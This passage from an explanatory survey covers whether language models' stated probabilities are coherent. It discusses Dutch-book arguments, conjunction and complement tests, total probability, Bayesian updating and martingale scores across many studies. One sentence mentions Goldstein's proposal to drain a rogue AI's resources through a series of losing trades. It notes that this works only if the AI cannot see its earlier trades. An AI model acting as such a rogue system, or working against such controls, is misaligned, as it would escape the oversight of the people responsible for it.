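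The probabilities are coherent within each style, since the predictor gives "coffee is not healthy" 0.2 in the formal case and 0.8 in the informal one. But a bettor could sell the system a ticket on "coffee is healthy" for 0.80 in a formal conversation and buy the same ticket for 0.20 in an informal one. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 0.60 whether or not coffee is healthy. In general, if the authors use the formal style with probabilities (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, the two prices differ by ρ, and the bettor makes a sure profit of ρ/2 per unit staked. More data or a larger model would not remove this difference, because it is part of the correct prediction.

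Dragonevskiy discusses the objection that the predictor is conditioning correctly on its evidence. In the training text, style is evidence about the author, and a reasoner can coherently give different probabilities on different evidence. Dragonevskiy replies that this evidence disappears when people use the model, because users choose the style and language of their questions, and whether coffee is healthy doesn't depend on how formally they ask.

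The objection and the reply concern different quantities. After a formal prompt, 0.8 is the right probability that the text will call coffee healthy. But it is a poor credence that coffee is healthy, and a user who wants a credence should get the same one whatever the prompt's style. The theorem also covers only a model that predicts its training text perfectly, so it does not show that a finished chatbot must have this fault. Developers can add training that rewards the same answer in every style.

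A text predictor estimates which word people would write next after a question that ends with "yes or no", and which number they would write after a request for a probability. These are different contexts, so learning to predict both well does not by itself make the probability of "yes" match the stated number.

Dragonevskiy also measured such gaps in small open models, using Russian questions that asked for "yes" or "no" and English questions that asked for "true" or "false". The average profit per unit staked was 0.15 for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.02 for one with 3 billion and 0.06 for one with 7 billion. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but not about the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers, where its knowledge was weaker. These results are consistent with the theorem but, as Dragonevskiy acknowledges, do not test it. Weaker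 ability in one of the languages could produce similar gaps.

### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* makes a broader argument about the probabilities that models state. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a model might give any of three estimates of how likely they are.

| View | Model's probability for the view | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
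| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent, since A and B sum to "A or B" in every row. But if someone asks for the three probabilities in separate conversations, and the program always picks the most probable answer, the results are incoherent. It answers 30% for A and 40% for B, both from the first view. For "A or B" it answers 30% instead of 70%, because the second and third views both give 30% and together outweigh the first. A bettor who sells the model tickets on A and on B at these prices, and buys a ticket on "A or B" from it, gains 0.40 whatever happens. Picking answers at random according to their probabilities is no better, because even the same question can then get conflicting answers.

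Goldstein notes that a person with the same three views could average them. For A this gives 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%. The averages for B and "A or B" are 25% and 46%, so the three numbers are coherent.

The example shows that a next-word predictor can be incoherent, which is a weaker claim than the "never" in Goldstein's title. A program could calculate the same averages from the same model by reading the probabilities of all possible answers instead of taking only the most probable one. The incoherence in the example therefore comes from the readout, not from the prediction of words.

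A model could also learn to write "21%" itself. Goldstein considers this unlikely, because texts contain varied claims about likelihood and a good predictor has to spread its probability over them. This is a fair description of training on existing text, but developers can then train the model on the accuracy of its stated numbers, and it would still be a next-word predictor. If they use the Brier score, the best number for the model to state is its average, 21%.

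Goldstein accepts that the argument does not apply within a single conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers of 30% and 40% can reply 70% to the third question. One of Goldstein's proposals for AI safety is to drain a rogue AI's resources through a series of losing trades. This would therefore work reliably only if the AI could not see its previous trades.

The argument also leaves much of the measured incoherence unexplained. It assumes that the model's token probabilities are coherent across questions. If they were, whenever 30% was the most probable answer for A, 70% would be the most probable answer for "not A", so picking the most probable answer would never break the complement rule. Li and colleagues collected Qwen3.8-27B's stated numbers at temperature 0, yet those numbers broke the rule by 0.122 on average. The model's first-token probabilities, which Goldstein's argument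 assumes are coherent, broke it by 0.293. By contrast, Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 obeyed the complement rule almost perfectly.

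## Language models' probabilities for logically related statements

A model's answers to related questions can contradict each other even when every probability comes from the same readout. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking about statements and their combinations one at a time and checking the answers against the rules of probability. Models from 2023 made many of the same errors as people. The best models from late 2026 follow several rules almost exactly when a question amounts to a calculation, and most of their remaining contradictions come from questions that call for judgement.

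### Tests from psychology

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, borrowed a method that psychologists use on people. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England, and asked for the probability of each event and of several combinations. They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that must give zero if the answers are coherent. Two of these identities, in their numbering, are

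Z1 = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z3 = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

Suppose a forecaster's underlying probabilities are 0.5 for rain, 0.4 for cold, 0.2 for both and 0.7 for at least one, which leaves 0.2 for "cold but not rainy". Z1 and Z3 are then both zero. Now suppose the forecaster gives answers closer to 0.5, reporting an underlying probability p as 0.8p + 0.1 on average. The five average answers, in the same order, are 0.50, 0.42, 0.26, 0.66 and 0.26. Z1 is still 0.50 + 0.42 − 0.26 − 0.66 = 0, but Z3 is 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.10.

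The upward bias adds 0.1 to every answer. Z1 adds two answers and subtracts two, so the bias cancels, while Z3 adds two and subtracts one, so 0.1 remains. An identity that adds three answers and subtracts one would equal 0.20. Random errors that are too high as often as too low average out in all of these identities.

People's judgments follow this pattern, and so did those of all four models, although the larger models deviated less from probability theory. Testing the complement rule does not reveal the shift toward 0.5, because the answers for a statement and its negation, 0.8p + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − p) + 0.1, always sum to 1.

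Psychologists have explained the human pattern as a result of sampling from memory. In the Bayesian Sampler model, a person recalls or imagines N cases, counts how many fit, and allows for the small sample by mixing in a prior centred on 0.5. If each case fits with probability p and the prior has strength β, the average answer is (Np + β)/(N + 2β), which is 0.8p + 0.1 for N = 8 and β = 1. A rival model leaves out the prior and assumes that people misread some of the cases. Misreading one case in ten gives an average of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which is also 0.8p + 0.1.

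Zhu and Griffiths accept that the models' answers don't distinguish between the two explanations. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because next-word prediction can be described as a form of Bayesian inference. This is a conjecture, and the identities alone give it little support, because a system that answered 0.5 to every question would also score zero on Z1 and deviate on Z3.

A year later, Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, still found frequent errors in seven models. GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 59% of pairs, and in 56% when it was prompted to think step by step. It gave a more specific version of a claim a lower probability than the original in 66% of pairs. The test counted equal probabilities as failures, although they break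 no rule of probability, so GPT-4o gave the more specific version a higher probability in at most 34% of pairs.

### GPT-5 and human judges

Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, researchers asked people how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win certain states and combinations of states. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 the same 78 questions. They ran the model 553 times, each time telling it to answer as a person with the age, gender, education and home state of one of the human participants.

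| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" more probable than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" less probable than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of the "and" errors where "A and B" exceeded both | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Average distance of P(A) + P(not A) from 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average distance of the four combinations for two states from 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |

GPT-5's errors were also much smaller than people's. Many of these errors probably involved states where it gave one candidate a very high chance of winning. For example, it gave Trump about 91% in Missouri and 68% in Ohio. If the two results tend to go together, the probability that Trump wins both had to be close to 68%, so an overestimate of a few points would put it above 68% and break the rule.

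GPT-5 may have given near-perfect complements because it could see its earlier answers. To imitate human memory, Imannezhad and colleagues let it see its seven most recent questions and answers. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 judged Biden's chances in Ohio after Trump's, its earlier answer was still visible and it could subtract that number from 100. The single-state answers soon dropped out of view during the questions about combinations, which may be why errors with "and" and "or" remained. The researchers expect the memory window to matter little but did not vary it.

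They also found that the simulated people who made more errors with "and" made more with "or" (a correlation of 0.97, against 0.03 for real people), and they liken this to an early quantum model of human judgment. The complement rule offers a more ordinary explanation. "Biden wins Ohio or Missouri" is the negation of "Trump wins both". Suppose GPT-5's probabilities for these two statements sum to 1, as they do for single states. Then whenever it rates Trump winning both states as more likely than Trump winning Ohio, it must also rate "Biden wins Ohio or Missouri" as less likely than "Biden wins Ohio", so each error with "and" comes with an error with "or", and vice versa.

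Knowing the real result does not seem to have reduced GPT-5's errors. Its error rates fell further, to 12.9% for "and" and 14.7% for "or", when the researchers asked about unnamed candidates in 2028.

### Separate questions and graded evidence

Models' probabilities for a statement and its negation seem less consistent when the model cannot see its earlier answers. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave 16 models descriptions of 60 everyday situations, such as a student preparing for an exam. In separate requests, it asked for the probability that an outcome would happen, such as the student passing, and the probability that it would not. The two answers should sum to 100%, but on average they summed to 110% for GPT-5.4, and the other models ranged from 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 117% for GLM-4.7-flash. All these models have since been superseded. When the description stated the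 relevant success rate, the sums were exactly 100%, so the models were inconsistent only when they had to form their own estimates.

Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its probabilities for success and failure sum to more than 100%, and pessimistic if they sum to less. But their score, P(success) + P(failure) − 100, cannot distinguish optimism from pessimism, because swapping the two probabilities leaves it unchanged. In one set of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave success an average probability of 49.8% and failure 56.4%, so it is classed as an optimist even though it rated failure more likely. The score measures whether a model gives too much probability to the two descriptions together, as Jev did, or too little.

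For five of the models, *OptimismBench* also reports how often "A and B" received a higher probability than one of its parts. In English, this happened in 0% of cases for Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. A second test checked whether the models' probabilities moved steadily in the expected direction as the evidence grew stronger. The same five models reversed the expected order in 28% to 33% of cases.

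Cho and Koshiyama describe both tests as axioms of probability, and conclude that training after the initial text-prediction stage corrects violations of simple rules more readily than violations of rules that involve several steps. The conjunction rule does follow from the axioms, but the expected order in the graded test does not. Suppose a model gives students a 60% chance of passing after two hours of study and 50% after four. If half of the students study for each length of time, then 30% of all students study for two hours and pass, and 25% study for four hours and pass. This is a valid probability distribution, and it looks wrong only because studying usually helps in the real world.

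If one statement implied the other, the axioms of probability would fix the order of their probabilities. When only the evidence changes, a reversal is a mistake of judgment, or no mistake if the extra evidence is ambiguous. A reversal rate of about 30% is still poor, since randomly ordered answers would reverse about half of the pairs. But the rate counts a change from 61% to 60% the same as one from 80% to 40%, so most of the reversals may be small fluctuations.

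### The law of total probability

Conditional probabilities do have to obey the law of total probability. If exactly one of several cases z must hold, P(X) must equal the sum of P(z) × P(X given z) over all the cases. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on this rule in October 2026. The study was prompted by Scientist AI, a system under development at LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Scientist AI can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and its training penalises inconsistencies that would make the two routes disagree. Potash wanted to know whether the two routes already agree in ordinary models.

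In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Careful sources are right in 85% of their reports and careless ones in 55%. The Vigoum Gazette and another source report that the plant will not close, and the third reports that it will. The item also gives the sources' track records. The unknown case z is whether the Gazette is careful.

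From this evidence, the correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. Without the Gazette's report, the probability of closure would be about 0.42, or odds of 0.73 to 1. A careful source is 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, times as likely to report "will not close" when that is true as when it is false. If the Gazette is careful, its report therefore lowers the odds of closure to 0.13 to 1, a probability of 0.114. For a careless source the factor is only 0.55/0.45, or 1.2, which leaves a probability of 0.374. The law of total probability then gives

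0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.029 + 0.278 = 0.307,

which is also the correct direct answer.

Potash asked the model the five questions for each such item in separate calls, without including its other answers. The gap is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the sum. A model that answered 0.40 for closure but got the other four questions right would have a gap of 0.41. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

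Other items concerned machine faults or claims with several linked parts. Some items stated every number, while others used only words such as "usually". The table shows the results. An asterisk marks a persistent gap whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Mean gap | Rewording noise | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer | Correlation of gap and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
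| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08* | 400 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27* | 16,900 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28* | 4,400 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35* | 1,100 | 0.40 |

For the two most coherent models, the direct answer differed from the sum by less than 2 percentage points on average. All seven models followed simpler rules closely even in separate calls, with probabilities for a full set of cases typically summing to within 0.02 of 1. They also did well on items about sources or machines that stated every number. The gaps were largest on verbally described items where a claim was true only if all its parts were, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

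The study also included questions about cause and effect, and two of the rare errors there show how a gap can arise. In one item, a laboratory had charged some batteries slowly and others fast. Slow charging was more common for batteries from the older production line, which kept their capacity better when charged that way. Asked what would happen if someone charged a randomly chosen battery slowly, DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the success rate of the batteries that the laboratory had charged slowly (132 out of 196). The correct answer is 0.605, because a random battery is less likely to come from the older line than one the laboratory had charged slowly. DeepSeek had answered every question about the two lines correctly, and combining those answers gives 0.605. GLM made the same kind of mistake about fast charging.

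### Noise and persistent incoherence

A gap can appear because a model answers somewhat differently each time or because its judgments conflict. To tell these apart, Potash asked some items in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". Gaps of 0.6, 0 and −0.6 for the same item would suggest noise, since they average zero, while gaps of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would suggest a conflict, since they persist across wordings.

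The calculation treats each gap as a fixed value for the item plus random noise. Potash estimates the noise variance by taking the variance of the gaps across each item's three wordings and averaging it over all items. An average of three gaps still contains a third of that variance, so Potash squares each item's average gap, takes the mean over all items, and subtracts a third of the noise variance. The square root of the result is the persistent gap, which would be about zero for a model whose answers were noisy but coherent.

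Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap and similar noise, but Gemini's persistent gap is more than twice as large. Averaging repeated answers should therefore help GLM more than Gemini. On most items, DeepSeek's direct answer almost equals the sum, so its persistent gap comes from a few items. Its persistent gap is 0.27 and its mean gap only 0.15 because large errors count for more in the persistent gap.

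The persistent gaps rest on only 57 items, so they are too uncertain to rank the models precisely. Opus's estimate is 0.00, but its interval extends to 0.14, so it may be no more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol. Each wording got only one answer, so the noise includes variation that would occur even if the same question were repeated. The three wordings were also very similar, so the persistent gap may include conflict that more thorough rewording would remove.

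For most models, the persistent gaps put the direct answer above the sum on some items and below it on others. Haiku's direct answers were 0.14 above the sum on average and Gemini's were 0.11 below it, but these average differences explain only a small part of the gaps, so adding or subtracting a constant would not make the answers coherent.

Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, though they differ from the others in many ways besides length. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of each question within each model. The correlation between the gap and the number of tokens ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 and was never clearly different from zero. This comparison uses only the natural variation in length, so it doesn't show what would happen if a user told a model to reason for longer.

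### Gaps as a sign of error

Every item has a known correct answer, so Potash could also test whether incoherent answers are less accurate. Within each model, larger gaps were associated with larger errors in the direct answer (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). The average error was two to five times as large for gaps above 0.5 as for gaps of at most 0.1, although GPT-6.1 Sol had only two gaps above 0.5 and Opus had four.

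Potash points out that part of this relation is mechanical. The gap can't be larger than the combined errors of the direct answer and the sum, so if the gap is 1, at least one of the two must be off by 0.5 or more. The correlation would also be positive if the two errors were independent, because the direct answer's error is part of the gap. If both errors were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the rank correlation would be about 0.37. The observed values are higher, perhaps because difficult questions make both answers worse, but most of the relation may be mechanical.

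The warning is still useful, because a user can calculate the gap without knowing the correct answer. But the gap doesn't show which of the two numbers to believe. When the gap was above 0.5, the sum was closer to the truth in 64% of Gemini's cases but only 28% of Haiku's.

### Populations and their parts

The law of total probability also applies to groups of people. Suppose a model estimates that 40% of a population supports a policy. When asked separately about the younger and older halves of that population, it estimates 30% and 70% support. Those estimates imply 50% support overall, which contradicts the first answer.

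Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, tested frontier models by repeatedly splitting populations in two, describing each subgroup in the prompt, and comparing the weighted average of the subgroup estimates with the direct estimate for the whole. The two should match, but they often differed in several subject areas. When the models answered in the role of people from each group, the averages from smaller groups often matched data from real people better than the direct estimates did. Wolf and colleagues call this the macro fallacy, and suggest that models have relevant information about subgroups but do not reliably use it when estimating for the whole. Combining estimates for the parts does not improve accuracy on every kind of question. In Potash's study, a model's sum was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39% to 49% of all cases.

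Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, measured the size of such discrepancies for numbers of people. The US census divides areas called tracts into block groups, so a tract's population is the sum of its block groups' populations. In November 2026, they reported the models' estimates for 30 tracts around Chicago and the 89 block groups within them, with a separate request for each area. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, the sum of the block group estimates differed from the model's own estimate for the tract by a median of 12.0% and 12.6%, respectively. Variation between runs could explain only about 5% to 6%. Here the researchers did vary how much GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned, but more reasoning did not reduce its discrepancy, which was 12.0% at low effort, 12.6% at medium and 13.4% at high.

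The main cause was that the models' estimates leaned towards typical values, much as in Zhu and Griffiths's identities. When one block group had ten times as many people as another, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates typically differed by a factor of four and Grok's by a factor of 2.2. Shah and colleagues illustrate the effect with a rule that gives every tract the typical tract size and every block group the typical block group size. Under this rule, two block groups add up to 36% less than their tract, and five add up to 59% more. Most of the models they tested erred in the same directions, though usually by less.

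In a larger study of 300 tracts, Shah and colleagues included some that consist of a single block group. The models' estimates for these areas were 17% to 29% lower when the prompt called the area a block group instead of a tract. Shah and colleagues treat any such difference as the model's own error, because the area is the same. But the label is also evidence of population, since tracts usually have more people than block groups. An estimator that doesn't know that this tract has only one block group can reasonably give a lower number for "block group". The prompts for different areas also contain different information, and best guesses based on different information don't have to add up. Potash's items avoid this problem, because every question about an item comes with the same records.

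## How language models revise probabilities when evidence arrives

A model's probabilities can be coherent both before and after it sees new evidence, even if the change between them is incoherent. Bayes' rule determines how far a piece of evidence should move a credence, and the martingale property requires the expected change to be zero before the evidence is seen.

### Bayes' rule and the martingale property

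Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a statement divided by the probability of its negation:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio comes from the example of Mr. Holmes's burglar alarm. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the same evidence shifts every credence by the same amount on the log-odds scale.

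Suppose a doctor estimates a 0.7 probability that a patient has an infection, or odds of 7 to 3. A test is positive for 9 in 14 infected patients and 1 in 6 uninfected patients, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9/14 divided by 1/6, or 27/7. Multiplying the odds by this ratio raises them to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 3/7, which lowers the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5.

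The doctor considers the two results equally likely, so the expected credence after the test is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.7, the credence the doctor started with. This is an example of the martingale property, that the average of a person's possible future credences, weighted by how likely each is, must equal their present credence. It follows from the law of total probability whenever the new credence equals the old conditional probability. The doctor's credence may therefore rise to 0.9 on one result only if it falls to 0.5 on the other. If a positive result had a probability of 90% and raised the credence only to 0.75, a negative result would have to lower it to 0.25.

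Suppose the doctor's probability of infection would rise from 0.7 to 0.9 after a positive result and to 0.8 after a negative one. The probabilities of "infected" and "not infected" sum to 1 at every stage, so checking the doctor's answers at any single moment would reveal no error. But if a ticket pays 1 when the patient is infected, a bettor can buy it from the doctor for 0.70 before the test and sell it back afterwards for at least 0.80.

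The martingale property is weaker than Bayes' rule. A doctor who moves to 0.8 or 0.6 has the right average but moves only half as far as the evidence warrants, and a bettor who knows this can still profit. Before the test, the doctor considers 0.90 a fair price for a ticket on the infection that the bettor will refund if the result is negative. The bettor sells the doctor this ticket and buys it back for 0.80 if the result is positive, gaining 0.10. If the result is negative, the bettor gains nothing. If the bettor also sells the doctor a ticket for 0.05 that pays 0.10 on a positive result, the bettor gains 0.05 either way.

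The weights in the average are the reasoner's own probabilities for the evidence, which can be wrong. If the infection is more common than the doctor thinks, positive results will also be more common than the doctor expects, and the doctor's credences will rise on average even if every update follows Bayes' rule. A predictable drift in credences on real data can therefore come from mistaken beliefs instead of incoherent updating.

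### Updates compared with a model's own likelihoods

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether token probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires. In one item, they compared how likely a model was to continue "My favourite author is" with Jane Austen and with William Shakespeare. They then put "I prefer reading social observers" before the sentence and compared the two names again. The observed update is the change in the log-odds of one name against the other.

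To find the expected update, they reversed the order and measured how likely the model was to continue "I prefer reading" with "social observers" after a text that named Austen as the favourite, and after one that named Shakespeare. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities is the change that Bayes' rule requires. They then calculated the correlation between expected and observed updates over 6,460 pairs in ten categories. The table shows results for a smaller and a larger model from each family.

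| Family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope of observed on expected | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.2 and 12.0 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10.3 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8.0 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
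| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 14.8 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

Larger models agreed better with Bayes' rule, with a correlation of 0.91 between agreement and the logarithm of model size across all the models tested. But for every model, the slope of its actual updates against those Bayes' rule requires was well below the ideal value of 1. Even for the largest Qwen model, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 typically multiplied the odds by only about 3.

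A correlation does not measure that shortfall, because a model whose updates were always a tenth of the correct size would still score a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues chose it because the obvious alternative, the average squared difference between the two updates, has a worse flaw. If a model gave every token the same probability, its expected and observed updates would both be zero, and so would its error. They suspect this flaw explains an earlier result in which GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5.

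Measurement error may partly explain the low slopes. The evidence often consists of long phrases, and the probability of an exact phrase depends on many things besides the author in question. This adds random error to the expected updates, which flattens the fitted line. The slopes were lower for less probable phrases, which is consistent with this explanation.

The test also does not check whether the model's likelihoods are reasonable, so a model with absurd estimates of which readers like Austen could pass it. The models tested had at most 15 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text, so their token probabilities need not match the credences a chatbot would state.

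### Updating during long games

In some games, the rules determine the correct likelihoods. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated games with two actions, A and B, against an opponent of one of two types. In one example, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second plays it 63% of the time. Each A should therefore multiply the odds that the opponent is the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, and each B by 0.37/0.72, or about 0.51.

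The researchers asked the models which type they were facing, and also trained linear probes to read the type from the models' activations. In the early rounds, the probes' credences followed Bayes' rule much better than the models' own answers did. Both then got worse, and by round 10 the correlation between the probes' updates and the correct ones had fallen below half its initial value. In a poker game and a word game with a hidden impostor, where the likelihoods came from the models' own probabilities for each move, the correlation fell that far by the third turn.

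In the two-action games, Llama's slope started near 1 and then fell, so the model increasingly under-reacted to new moves. A user who tested only a few rounds would have missed this.

The probes may account for part of the decline. Sobotka and colleagues trained them on the opponent's true type, and correct log-odds keep growing as moves accumulate, so a simple probe may fall behind late in the game. But the probes cannot fully explain the decline, because the models' stated credences, which were measured without probes, also deteriorated. The models also made some use of this internal information. When the researchers shifted the activations towards a different opponent strategy, the models' play moved in the corresponding direction in around 70% of the two-action games, compared with 50% expected by chance.

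### Does the first opinion predict the change?

A model's credences can also change while it reasons, without outside evidence. The martingale property still applies, so if reasoning predictably strengthens the model's initial credence in a claim, that credence should have been higher from the start.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this by fitting a line to many credences and the changes that followed them:

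change in credence = constant + M × credence before the change.

The Martingale Score, M, is the slope of the change in credence against the prior credence. If M is 0.1, a credence of 0.9 rises by 0.04 more per reasoning step than a credence of 0.5 does. He et al. call a positive slope belief entrenchment because high credences tend to rise relative to low ones. If the slope is negative, differences between credences tend to shrink.

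The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and rated the credence it expressed at each step. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. The average slope was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 slopes differed clearly from zero.

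Instructions made little difference overall. The average slope was 0.075 without any special prompt, 0.072 with one that encouraged critical thinking and 0.082 with one that told the model to favour its first opinion. Strangely, the only three negative slopes in step-by-step reasoning came from this last prompt, all in decisions about papers.

A model can score zero without reasoning well. A model that never changes its credences scores exactly zero, although most people would call it entrenched. A model that adds 0.1 to every credence also scores exactly zero, because the constant term absorbs the shift.

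A positive score can also arise when good reasoning corrects first answers that are too cautious. Suppose events that a model initially puts at 80% happen 90% of the time, and events it puts at 20% happen 10% of the time. Good reasoning would then raise the high credences and lower the low ones. This should make the final forecasts more accurate, but He and colleagues found that in forecasting, combinations with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. A score near 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% gets, and a score of 0.04 to one slightly worse. Excess caution is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation in forecasting. However, the finding is a correlation, and it did not hold for decisions about papers.

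### Noise in the measured credence

The slope is also unreliable because the credence before the change appears on both sides of the equation. Suppose a model's credence stays at 0.70, but a judge reads it as 0.75 at one step and 0.70 at the next. The first reading is too high, so the credence appears to fall by 0.05; if it were too low, the credence would appear to rise. Random errors in the judge's readings therefore create a negative slope even if the model updates perfectly.

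Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of this bias in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. If the true credences have variance V and the reading errors have variance σ², the slope for an ideal reasoner tends to −σ²/(V + σ²) instead of zero. With standard deviations of 0.2 for the credences and 0.05 for the errors, that is −0.0025/0.0425, or about −0.06. This is as large in magnitude as many of the positive slopes that He and colleagues reported. Such noise lowers the slopes, so it cannot explain why they are positive, and the true slopes may be larger. However, a judge who systematically understated the confidence of tentative early wording could produce a positive slope.

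The correction uses the reading from one step earlier, b(t−1), as what statisticians call an instrument. Let b(t) be the current reading and Δb(t) the change from it to the next one. The corrected slope is

Cov(Δb(t), b(t−1)) / Cov(b(t), b(t−1)),

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. The error in b(t−1) occurs in neither b(t) nor Δb(t), so it averages out. This works only if the errors at different steps are independent, and it requires three readings in a row. In a simulation of an ideal Bayesian with noisy readings, the ordinary slope was −0.035 and the corrected one 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

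Akke and colleagues applied the corrected test to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model chose chemical and biological experiments over ten rounds and received the results after each round. A judge model used each model's reasoning to estimate its credence that each ingredient or setting belonged to the best combination. The slopes were negative at every step, which means the models over-reacted to new data. Their credences moved about three times as much after the first results as they did later.

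A second measure, which compares how far credences move with how much uncertainty they lose, gave the same result. Uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and movement is the sum of the squared changes in those probabilities. In the infection example, uncertainty starts at 0.42 and ends at 0.18 or 0.50, so it falls by 0.08 on average. The probabilities of "infected" and "not infected" each change by 0.2, so movement is also 0.08. For any reasoner with the martingale property, movement and the loss of uncertainty are equal on average. A credence that swings from 0.7 to 0.9 and back has a total movement of 0.16 but loses no uncertainty, and a model whose credences often do this is over-reacting. The models' credences still moved too much after a correction for noise.

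Mistaken ideas about chemistry cannot be the main cause of the models' over-reaction, because the models over-reacted just as much when the researchers replaced the chemistry with meaningless labels. The researchers needed to test this because a coherent scientist with overconfident, mistaken ideas about chemistry would also show negative slopes as the data corrected those ideas.

These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, whose models received no new data while they reasoned. A model may become more committed to an opinion as it reasons without new data and still give too much weight to the next result it receives.

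### Predictions that drift on self-generated data

A model can also generate its own evidence. Suppose someone starts with no view about a coin's bias, sees six heads in eight flips, and gives heads a probability of 7/10 on the next flip. Heads would raise this to 8/11 and tails would lower it to 7/11. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, these average 0.7. Imagining the next flip cannot change the prediction on average, because an imagined flip provides no new information about the coin.

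In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether a language model's predictions drift as it generates more data. They illustrate the danger with a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a model to generate the rest, to decide whether to stop early. If the predictions drift, the forecast for a given patient depends on whether the model generates that patient's result first or last.

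The researchers showed models such as Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of 50 coin flips and had them continue it many times. They compared the average at each position with the range that a Bayesian model would produce. They also checked whether the relation between two generated flips depended on how far apart they were. Most models passed over 25 new flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. More models drifted over 100 flips. When the data were numbers from a bell curve instead of coin flips, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short texts about symptoms and disease.

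Long continuations are a severe test because if a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations.

Passing the drift test proves little, because a model that ignored the data and always gave heads a 50% probability would not drift. A model that repeated its first answer forever would not drift either. If 70% of its runs began with heads, 70% of the answers at every later position would also be heads, even though the model would be treating one random answer of its own as conclusive evidence.

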